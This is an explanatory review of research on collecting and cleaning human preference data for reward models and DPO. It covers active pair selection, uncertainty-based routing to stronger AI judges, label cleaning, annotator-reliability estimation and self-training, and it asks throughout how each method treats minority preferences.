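The fourth rule in the table comes from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). Zhao and Jun think that classical design optimizes the wrong quantity. D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design, which targets the least certain prediction, shrink confidence intervals wherever they are wide. But an interval that lies entirely above zero already identifies the winner, even if it is wide. Their rule scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of the estimated gap. With a half-width of $2s$, the three pairs score 0.2, 2 and −1.

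They also construct a case in which this matters a great deal. It has $d$ unrelated kinds of pair, one with a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule that follows interval width needs a number of labels proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

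The analysis assumes that one true reward function generates every label and that no pair is an exact tie. Under those assumptions, a pair that splits people 52/48 has a right answer that is hard to determine, so it is worth collecting many labels for it. If the split instead reflects taste, the rule uses much of the labeling budget to determine which option slightly more people prefer.

A rule can also keep asking about uncertain cases in a way that doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. Some exploration methods favour answers whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain. If the good answer is the baseline and hasn't come up yet, such a method keeps drawing the two bad answers and comparing them with each other, which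 doesn't reduce its uncertainty about how either compares with the good one.

Li and Yan prove that one published method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this. The number of rounds it stays stuck grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At a ratio of 20, it stays stuck for over 200 million rounds. Their remedy compares an answer from the current model with one from its previous version, but their guarantee covers only a fixed list of answers to a single prompt.

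### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

The earlier *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) selected pairs by double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the best response under each. It improved the reward model but left the language model unchanged. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues update both as labels arrive. They report savings of more than ten times, and say related work had reported two to five times.

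They started with Gemma 9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters, and used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. The sixteen responses to each prompt form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members adds the output of a small trainable network to that of a small random network that never changes. Because the fixed networks differ, the members' predictions differ until training data bring them into agreement. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's parameters. The pair with the highest variance in predictions across the ensemble gets the label, and the reward model and the language model both change slightly after each batch.

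Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training:

- Offline training collects all labels on responses from the starting model, then fits the reward model, then trains the language model.
- Periodic training repeats that process every 400 batches, with fresh responses from the latest model.
- Online training updates both models after every batch and labels a random two of the sixteen responses.
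- Information-directed exploration is online training plus the variance rule.

Each trained model was scored by how often its answers would beat the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000.

The much-quoted thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels, and extended it. By that projection, a million labels with their method would achieve the same win rate as a billion labels offline. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times the largest number tested, and a small error in the exponent $b$ would greatly change the estimated gain.

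The measured tenfold gain combines the effects of training online and asking about uncertain pairs. Part of the gain from online training comes from a small positive constant added to each reinforcement signal, without which performance eventually collapses. Comparing information-directed exploration with online training on random pairs isolates the effect of pair selection. Asghari and colleagues plot both, and the selected pairs give a clear further improvement. They credit online learning and exploration with large gains each, but show the split only as curves, without giving figures.

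The simulated human in these experiments was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each label at random according to its predicted probability, so in the 70/30 case it would choose the detailed answer 30% of the time. But each label is drawn independently, so no simulated annotator consistently picks the detailed answer across prompts, as a real minority might. The same reward model also graded the finished models. The results show that the method quickly learns one reward function from noisy labels, but they can't show how it handles people who really disagree.

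Every prompt gets exactly one label, so the model's confidence affects which answers people compare but never removes a topic. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work. A gate that also selected prompts could skip whole subjects on which the model is confidently wrong.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random sampling in online DPO. It trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. AI judges provided the labels, ranging from DeBERTa, a small and easily fooled reward model, to GPT-5.

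Oh and colleagues first select the prompts on which the language model's output is least predictable, a kind of entropy that doesn't directly measure which response people would prefer. From those prompts, they then take the response pairs with the largest reward margin, as implied by the model being trained. Although they call the method uncertainty-based, its second stage chooses the pairs on which the model is most confident.

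The table gives a selection of their results. Capability change is the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Capability change: random | Capability change: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
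| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate, and with the GPT-5 judges it usually did worse. It also took about 20 times as long as random sampling, with each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating taking 181 seconds instead of 9. That extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge answers in seconds. It would matter less if each label came from a paid expert, since active learning is meant to save human time by using more computing time.

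The only benefit Oh and colleagues found from active selection was stability. Some runs collapsed. In one, Gemma-2B's answers grew shorter until the model returned nothing, while its judged win rate rose above 70%. On the harmlessness task, with two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost about 10 to 12 points of capability on average under random selection and almost none under active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile models.

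The evidence for this is thin. Each setting had three runs, and an average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is roughly what one collapse and two normal runs would produce. The pattern did not hold on the instruction-following task. Active selection was the method that collapsed in the table's last row, and with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

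### Why the two studies differ

The headline results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold gain is over offline training, whereas the random baseline in Oh and colleagues' experiments already trains online and so includes any benefit from doing so. The selection rules also differ, with one based on disagreement within an ensemble and the other on large margins. Asghari and colleagues use the labels to fit a separate reward model, while DPO trains the language model on them directly.

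Melikidze and colleagues tested many rules under the same conditions, which helps to show which of these differences matter. Thirty open language models wrote the candidate responses, and a large language model scored each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The team used each resulting dataset to train one model by DPO and, separately, a reward model.

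Their rules include InfoMax, which, like Asghari and colleagues' rule, picks the pair with the widest range between its optimistic and pessimistic win probabilities. They also propose two rules of their own, which favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. DeltaUCB scores one response at the top of its confidence interval and the other at the bottom, then picks the pair with the largest gap. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other.

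| Rule | Gain from DPO, average of four benchmarks | Gain for reward models, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Small model against large model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Selecting comparisons purely by uncertainty hurt DPO but not reward models. With DPO, InfoMax scored 0.030 below random selection, well beyond the 0.008 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a significant difference. With reward models, it scored 0.019 above random selection, just short of their threshold of 0.02. They argue that DPO needs clear contrasts, and that comparing two similarly strong answers gives it a noisy signal. That would fit Asghari and colleagues' success with a similar rule, since their labels go to a reward model first.

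It doesn't explain Oh and colleagues' result, because their rule also favoured large gaps. The most likely reason is the pool of candidate responses. When thirty models of different sizes write the responses, a large predicted gap usually reflects a real difference in quality. Oh and colleagues instead compared two responses from the same small model, which tend to be similar, and estimated the gap from that model's own implied rewards. Neither team ran an experiment to confirm this explanation.

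With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. Favoring large gaps has a drawback when the annotators are people, though, because it rarely selects questions that divide them. In the 70/30 case, for example, the gap is only about 0.85. Developers who follow this advice should get cleaner labels, partly because they will ask fewer of these questions. The method in the last row of the table is the extreme case. It pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a much larger model and counts the larger model's response as the better one. This gave the best DPO score without any judgments, but by far the worst reward model.

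### Sending doubtful cases to another model

Developers can send uncertain cases to a stronger AI instead of a person, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model compares two responses directly and outputs a predicted gap in quality and a score $u$, which grows with the pair's distance from the training data. If $u$ is below a threshold, the system uses the predicted gap. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before answering, judges the pair.

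They deliberately route on epistemic uncertainty alone, arguing that a better judge won't bring much improvement where people are divided.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 92.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which style can mislead the model, sending 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing. The advantage over random routing was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of contests on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with none.

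These results support the premise of active learning that a reward model's epistemic uncertainty gives some indication of where it is wrong, but the indication is uneven. On RewardBench's safety questions, random routing of 42.5% of pairs reached 91.6% and uncertainty routing only 90.0%, so the model must have been wrong about some safety cases without being uncertain. On RM-Bench's safety questions, uncertainty routing was about one point ahead.

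Xu and colleagues convert a win from the judge into a probability close to 1 that the winning answer is better, and a tie into exactly 0.5. If the contested 70/30 pair is unfamiliar enough to reach the judge, the training signal therefore can't be 0.70. The verdicts also don't go back into the reward model, so similar pairs will need the judge again. They suggest feeding the verdicts back, and sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators to cover responses that the original preference data missed.

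## Removing, down-weighting or flipping labels the model doubts

After people have labelled a set of pairs, developers can use a model to decide which labels count. If the model favours a different response from the one the label favours, they can delete the pair, give it less weight in training, or flip the label. Many datasets hold only one label per pair. If the only label on the 70/30 pair comes from the minority who preferred the detailed answer, a reward model that has learned the general preference for short answers will favour the short one and disagree with that label.

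### The case for cleaning

Wrong labels do real damage in training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, split the expected loss on an input $x$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = (1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the label is wrong, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the true preference, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ is the loss against the wrong one. Ordinary training minimises the sum, so a large enough model also fits the mistakes.

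In an early version of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting data, but the resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started with. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Many cleaning methods also rely on networks' tendency to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual exceptions. Early in training, a mislabelled pair has a high loss because what the model has learned so far predicts the opposite label. A developer can treat the low-loss examples as clean and drop the rest. But this separates common patterns from rare ones, and a rare pattern may be correct. If few annotators hold a preference, their labels will also have a high loss early in training.

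Cleaning labels works when the bad ones are mistakes. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets, but not the test labels, and compared 15 existing methods for learning from noisy labels. All 15 had a lower squared error than ordinary training on every dataset. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, ordinary training had an error of 0.083 and the existing methods ranged from 0.080 to 0.066, while Pan and colleagues reached 0.063 with their own method. But every flipped label was wrong by construction, so the experiment couldn't show how these methods treat sincere minority judgments.

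### Finding suspect labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compiled 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. One of them, the reward-gap method, trains eight reward models on the dataset from different random seeds. It averages the eight values of $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$ for each pair and treats the pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled. The developer decides in advance what share of pairs to treat as mislabelled (Yeh and Li tried 10% to 40%), so a setting of 20% would remove 20% of the pairs even from a dataset with no errors. The models have also trained on the labels they are used to check, so they may have memorised some of the mistakes.

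Voting avoids the second problem by using six published reward models instead. A model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response the higher reward, however small the difference. Majority voting flags a label when at least four models vote against it, and a stricter version requires all six. Yeh and Li also tried a single AI judge, GPT-4o, which scores both responses from 1 to 10 and flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.

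Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, works with any classifier. Developers usually run it through the open-source tool Cleanlab. The method splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no label influences its own prediction. It then sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gives that class on examples carrying its label.

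Suppose the classifier gives "good" an average probability of 0.80 across responses labelled good, and "bad" an average of 0.60 across responses labelled bad. A response labelled good counts as a likely mistake if the classifier gives "bad" a probability of 0.65, because that is above 0.60. A response labelled bad does not count as a likely mistake if the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.75, because that is below 0.80. Using these averages as thresholds corrects for a classifier that is generally surer about one class than the other, but not for one that is confidently wrong about a particular kind of case.

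Pan and colleagues compare each label with the model's predictions for similar texts. Their method, SelectiveRM, gives a cost to every possible match between the label of example $i$ and the prediction for example $j$:

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two texts' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning), and the second is the mismatch between label and prediction. Among the sets of matches that cover a fixed share of the data, the method picks the one with the lowest total and leaves the remaining examples out of training. Pan and colleagues set that share to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate. Their proofs assume that similar texts have similar true scores, so a label that conflicts with the labels of similar texts looks like an error, whether it came from a slip or from an unusual taste.

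How the developer treats the flagged pairs matters as much as how the method found them. Suppose a method flags 1,000 pairs, of which 600 are mislabeled. Deleting them all removes the 600 mistakes but also loses 400 good labels. Flipping them all corrects the 600 but makes the other 400 wrong, so 40% of the flagged pairs end up with the wrong label. Giving them all half weight halves both the harm from the mistakes and the benefit from the good labels. Flipping therefore requires a much more accurate detector than deletion does.

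### What a high flag rate means

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. These include HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot responses, and SHP, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
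| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

They take the last two rows as evidence of severe corruption. That is probably too strong, since nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. The 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF are also exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so the classifier apparently saw each response alone and had to predict whether an annotator had chosen it. A label can be correct but hard to predict without seeing the alternative, because an annotator may reject a good response for a better one or choose a bad response over a worse one.

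A classifier that learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels on data with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, and SHP's 48% is close to that. The three datasets with low rates are the ones for which Pan and colleagues use absolute ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. A single response contains more information about such a rating than about whether it was preferred to another response. The flag rates may therefore reflect how predictable each kind of label is at least as much as how many labels are wrong.

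### Thirteen methods on four datasets

For PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li applied each method to four preference datasets and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on the cleaned datasets. URM, a published reward model that was not used in the cleaning, scored the trained models' responses. The table gives the average reward for the main methods. Scores are comparable within a column but not between columns.

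| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
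| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep 6,000 diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing pairs after a majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs helped on HH-RLHF but hurt results on the other three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it cut the reward to half of what the uncleaned data gave.

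To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so swapping the winner and loser doesn't help. Some flagged pairs also had correct labels, so flipping them introduced errors. The greetings are similar to the case of the PRISM annotator who gave the same reply to "Hello" three very different scores. People may have had little preference between the responses in some of the pairs that majority voting removes, and deleting those pairs does very little harm.

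Other results suggest that the gains don't come only from removing wrong labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models flagged as mislabeled cut the reward to 3.27, while also removing the less clear-cut pairs, which only a majority flagged, raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models also scored the first result far below the second, so a quirk of URM can't fully explain the gap. The paper gives no error bars across training runs, and an unstable run is one possible explanation.

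The method in the last row of the table ignores the labels and keeps 6,000 prompts on varied topics, which is under 4% of HH-RLHF. It still beat the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets. A higher reward after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the mislabelled pairs.

In Yeh and Li's tests, majority-vote removal beat uncleaned data in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and four datasets. It was less dependable with other base models, where it won 11 of 16 comparisons and three of the five losses were on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, the reward-gap method scored below the 4.11 for uncleaned data at every share removed, falling steadily from 3.99 at 10% to 3.73 at 40%.

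### Reward models scoring reward models

The benchmark uses closely related reward models to clean the data and to score the result. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data. By their account, URM comes from the same family as at least four of the six models that voted on the labels. If that family shares a bias towards some style, the vote will remove pairs that contradict the bias, training will reinforce it, and URM will score the result higher for it.

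Yeh and Li checked their results with other scorers. Majority-vote removal also ranked first on all four datasets when scored by OffsetBias, which is not among the related models that Liu and colleagues list. GPT-4o compared answers to 200 prompts from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, and usually rated the cleaned model's answer at least as good. On a sample of 50, people's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from related models agreeing with each other.

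But none of these checks would detect the loss of a minority's preferences. Suppose cleaning deletes the labels for detailed answers and the trained model always answers briefly. A scorer that follows majority taste will give these answers a higher average reward, and most people in a small human check will also see an improvement, even though the 30 people who wanted detail are worse off. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a ground truth they can't measure how many correct labels a method removes, and warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

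### Cleaning 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies model-based cleaning on a far larger scale and combines it with human checking. In the first of its two stages, Liu and colleagues built up about a million pairs over eight rounds. Fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification, and language models labelled others. Each round used the retrieval rule described earlier, which fetches unverified pairs similar to a verified one, and fetches more of them when the reward model is less sure of the verified pair. If the reward model gives the verified winner a probability $p$ above 0.5, the rule fetches $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so it still fetches one pair at $p = 0.97$, where the model is nearly certain.

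The second stage involved no human annotation. Liu and colleagues kept the labels that the best first-stage reward model agreed with. They also used a "gold" reward model, trained on only the human-verified pairs. About 5 million pairs stayed in because their labels agreed with the gold model and with either the first-stage model or the language models. In total, they kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

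Liu and colleagues had put the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so those 14 million should not be counted as 14 million human opinions. Language models had written prompts or responses for over 99% of the whole collection, and in the automatic stage AI models were mostly checking other AI models' labels. The first stage also lost some disagreement, because annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they couldn't tell which response was better.

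Most of the gain came from the human work. In a test on the first round, filtering new pairs by human judgment raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the starting model. Filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which may be noise. The language models did 0.9 points better when they were given similar pairs that people had labelled.

"Human judgment" here involves more than asking people which answer they like. In a separate test, the gain was only 0.4 points when annotators saw just the conversation and the two responses. It rose to 1.1 points when they also had a description, drafted by a language model, of what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Liu and colleagues concede that telling annotators which qualities to look for makes them more consistent but may miss minority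 preferences.

Flipping worked well in this pipeline. By the eighth round of the first stage, a reward model trained on the filtered pairs scored 79.0, and adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 83.0. Without human guidance, the corresponding scores were 74.2 and 74.5. Liu and colleagues also had people judge random samples of the pairs the second stage had kept and those it had flipped.

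| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Flipping would leave 40% of the reversed pairs with the wrong label if the earlier models were the filter, but only 8% with the final combination. This may be why flipping helped here and mostly hurt in PrefCleanBench, where a later version of one of those earlier models was among the voters. But if the 8% held for all 14 million discarded pairs, flipping them would reverse about 1.1 million labels that people would have agreed with. Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of recycled pairs as purely empirical and stress that not all discarded pairs were wrong or useless.

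### Rating the annotators

If several people have labelled each pair, developers can estimate how reliable each annotator is and don't need a reward model to find the mistakes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapt a statistical method from 1979 for this. They assume that each pair $i$ has one true outcome $T_i$, which can be A, B or a tie, and that each annotator $j$ has a table of error rates $C^{(j)}$. The probability of outcome $t$, given all the labels $y_{ij}$, is then

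$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common outcome $t$ is overall and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $y$ when the truth is $t$. The method uses the current error rates to estimate the outcomes, then uses those outcomes to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats until the numbers settle.

In a pair where ties are impossible and A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, an annotator who is right 90% of the time might pick A while two who are right 60% of the time pick B. The probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if A is correct and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if B is correct. A therefore has an 80% probability of being correct, even though it lost the vote.

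Huang and colleagues drop the pairs that come out as ties and weight the others by how far reliable annotators agree. If $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, the weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. With equally reliable annotators and $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 70/30 pair 0.56 and a 60/40 pair 0.51. Contested pairs therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones, but all of that influence favours the estimated winner. The 30 dissenting labels in the 70/30 case reduce the push towards the short answer without adding any push towards the detailed one.

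Dropping ties has a bigger effect on the dataset. When Huang and colleagues simply combined the votes, 12% of pairs were ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Reliability estimation raised the share to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Many of the extra ties are presumably pairs that annotators disagreed on, and dropping ties removes them from training.

The team compared its method against confidence filtering on MultiPref, using Llama-3-8B and DPO. The filter used annotators' reported confidence in their own choices, so the experiment doesn't test filtering by a model's confidence. The results are win rates against older GPT-4 models, as scored by AI judges.

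| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Combined votes, least confident labels removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Reliability estimation only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Reliability estimation and agreement weights | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Reliability estimation did better than confidence filtering on all three measures, though its advantage on Arena-Hard was small unless the weights were added. Weighting pairs by agreement without estimating reliability brought no clear benefit. This may be because a split vote can result from either careless annotators or a real difference in taste, and the split alone isn't enough to tell which.

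Estimating reliability doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone who consistently prefers detailed answers when most annotators prefer short ones will appear to have a high error rate, so the method will give their votes less weight on every pair, including questions of fact on which they may be the best judge in the group. Huang and colleagues reply that the "true preference" summarises conflicting labels and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but using it in training has much the same effect. The method measures agreement with an estimated consensus, whereas the repeat labels discussed earlier measure whether people agree with themselves.

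The scores are also a weaker measure of individual annotators than they seem. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, reliability averaged 0.65, and Huang and colleagues found that most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled only a few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the team treated each position in the list of annotations as one person, though different people may have filled the same position on different pairs.

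### Disagreement removed before release

Some datasets are filtered before developers download them. The standard release of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed pairs, so a reward model trained on it would learn from few sharply contested pairs, and a developer could not recover the missing votes. Its makers later published the individual annotations, which let Huang and colleagues work with 11,824 pairs that include the disputed ones.

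Benchmarks are filtered in the same way. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test of reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair of responses comes with a written criterion, and three annotators independently chose the response that met it better. The team discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 examples in the final benchmark.

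The written criterion makes this filter easier to defend. If the criterion is brevity, someone who picks the longer answer has probably made a mistake, but without a criterion that choice could be a matter of taste. However, the three annotators were all PhD students in computer science, and a more varied group might well have read some of the criteria differently. The benchmark also contains few or no contested cases, so it can't show whether a reward model handles them badly.

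Written criteria could also help developers keep conflicting labels. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Describing the preference behind each pair helped avoid such conflicts and improved the language models' labelling, although the researchers think these findings need more study before anyone relies on them. In the 70/30 case, a developer could attach "wants a quick answer" to 70 labels and "wants an explanation" to the other 30, so that all 100 could stay in the training data without contradicting one another.

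## Letting a confident model supply labels or overrule its supervisor

Cleaning starts from labels that people have already given, but most pairs of responses never get one. A model can label these pairs at almost no cost. In self-training, developers train a teacher model on the human labels, have it label other pairs, and keep the pseudo-labels it gives with confidence above a threshold such as 0.95. They then train a student on the human labels and the pseudo-labels, and the student becomes the teacher for the next round.

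### The value of a threshold

If the teacher is well calibrated, at most about 5% of the labels it assigns with confidence above 0.95 should be wrong, but keeping only those labels shrinks the training set. *CoAct*, which proposes a way to combine human and machine labels, includes a useful rule for weighing the two. A label that is wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$ carries at most $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a correct one. This limit is 0.36 at an error rate of 20% and zero at 50%.

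Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 pairs and gets 80% of them right.

| Labels kept | Share wrong | Worth in clean labels, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20% | 360 |
| Most confident 500, calibrated teacher | 3% | 442 |
| Most confident 200, calibrated teacher | 1% | 192 |
| Most confident 500, overconfident teacher | 15% | 245 |

A moderate threshold works better than keeping everything, but a strict one discards too much. In the last row, the teacher's confidence implies 97% accuracy but its actual accuracy is 85%, so the developer would have done better with no threshold. The confidence scores look the same as in the second row, so the developer would need correct labels for some of the pairs to detect the difference.

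In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a strict filter, training strong models on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that a weak model was surest of. Although the weak model's confidence was mostly well calibrated, the filter helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Having less training data may not be the only reason, since confident cases also tend to be easy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. On hard puzzles, these models did no better than models without that training, and sometimes slightly worse.

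The rule also assumes that mistakes are random, but confident mistakes often share a cause, such as a teacher that always favours the longer answer. Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic mistakes on science questions at the same label accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but barely improved on them when the mistakes followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly.

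Repeating the loop can make this worse. If a reward model gives the short answer in the 70/30 case a probability of 0.70, the pair fails the threshold and gets no pseudo-label. An overconfident model that assigns the short answer 0.96 would label the pair "short preferred". Training on that label would raise the probability further, with no contrary label to lower it. More pairs would pass the threshold in the next round, even if the model had become no more accurate. One threshold can also admit far more cases from some groups of people than from others.

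Two experiments tested repeated rounds of training without new human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started with preference labels from a language model and retrained a reward model five times. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, had a model relabel its own training data twice and found no consistent improvement. They note that after many rounds a model might settle on whatever rule it learns most easily, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

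### Accepting some machine labels and asking people about the rest

Hybrid schemes keep the confident machine labels and reserve human effort for other cases. CoAct does this for maths and physics problems. The model answers each problem eight times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that reach the same final answer. The most common answer becomes the winner of a preference pair and the least common one the loser. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, CoAct can keep the model's own label if at least four of the eight attempts agree.

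Each round uses 1,675 problems, and 300 of the resulting pairs, about 18%, are checked. Rounds on the physics problems use only 500, so the same 300 checks cover 60%. Half the checks go to the least consistent pairs, and the other half go to confident pairs whose problems are least similar to those that earlier checks confirmed. In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, more than 80% of these confident pairs were wrong on each of the three datasets. Checking only low-confidence pairs would have missed these errors.

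After four rounds of CoAct, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best active-learning method in the comparison, which used only checked labels, reached 39.4%. CoAct also has the model write new problems for itself, so its gain doesn't come from self-labelling alone. Without the self-labelled pairs or the new problems, it scored 36.4%, and adding just the self-labelled pairs raised that to 41.2%. With Qwen3-4B, which started at 88.4%, all the methods finished within 1.3 points of each other.

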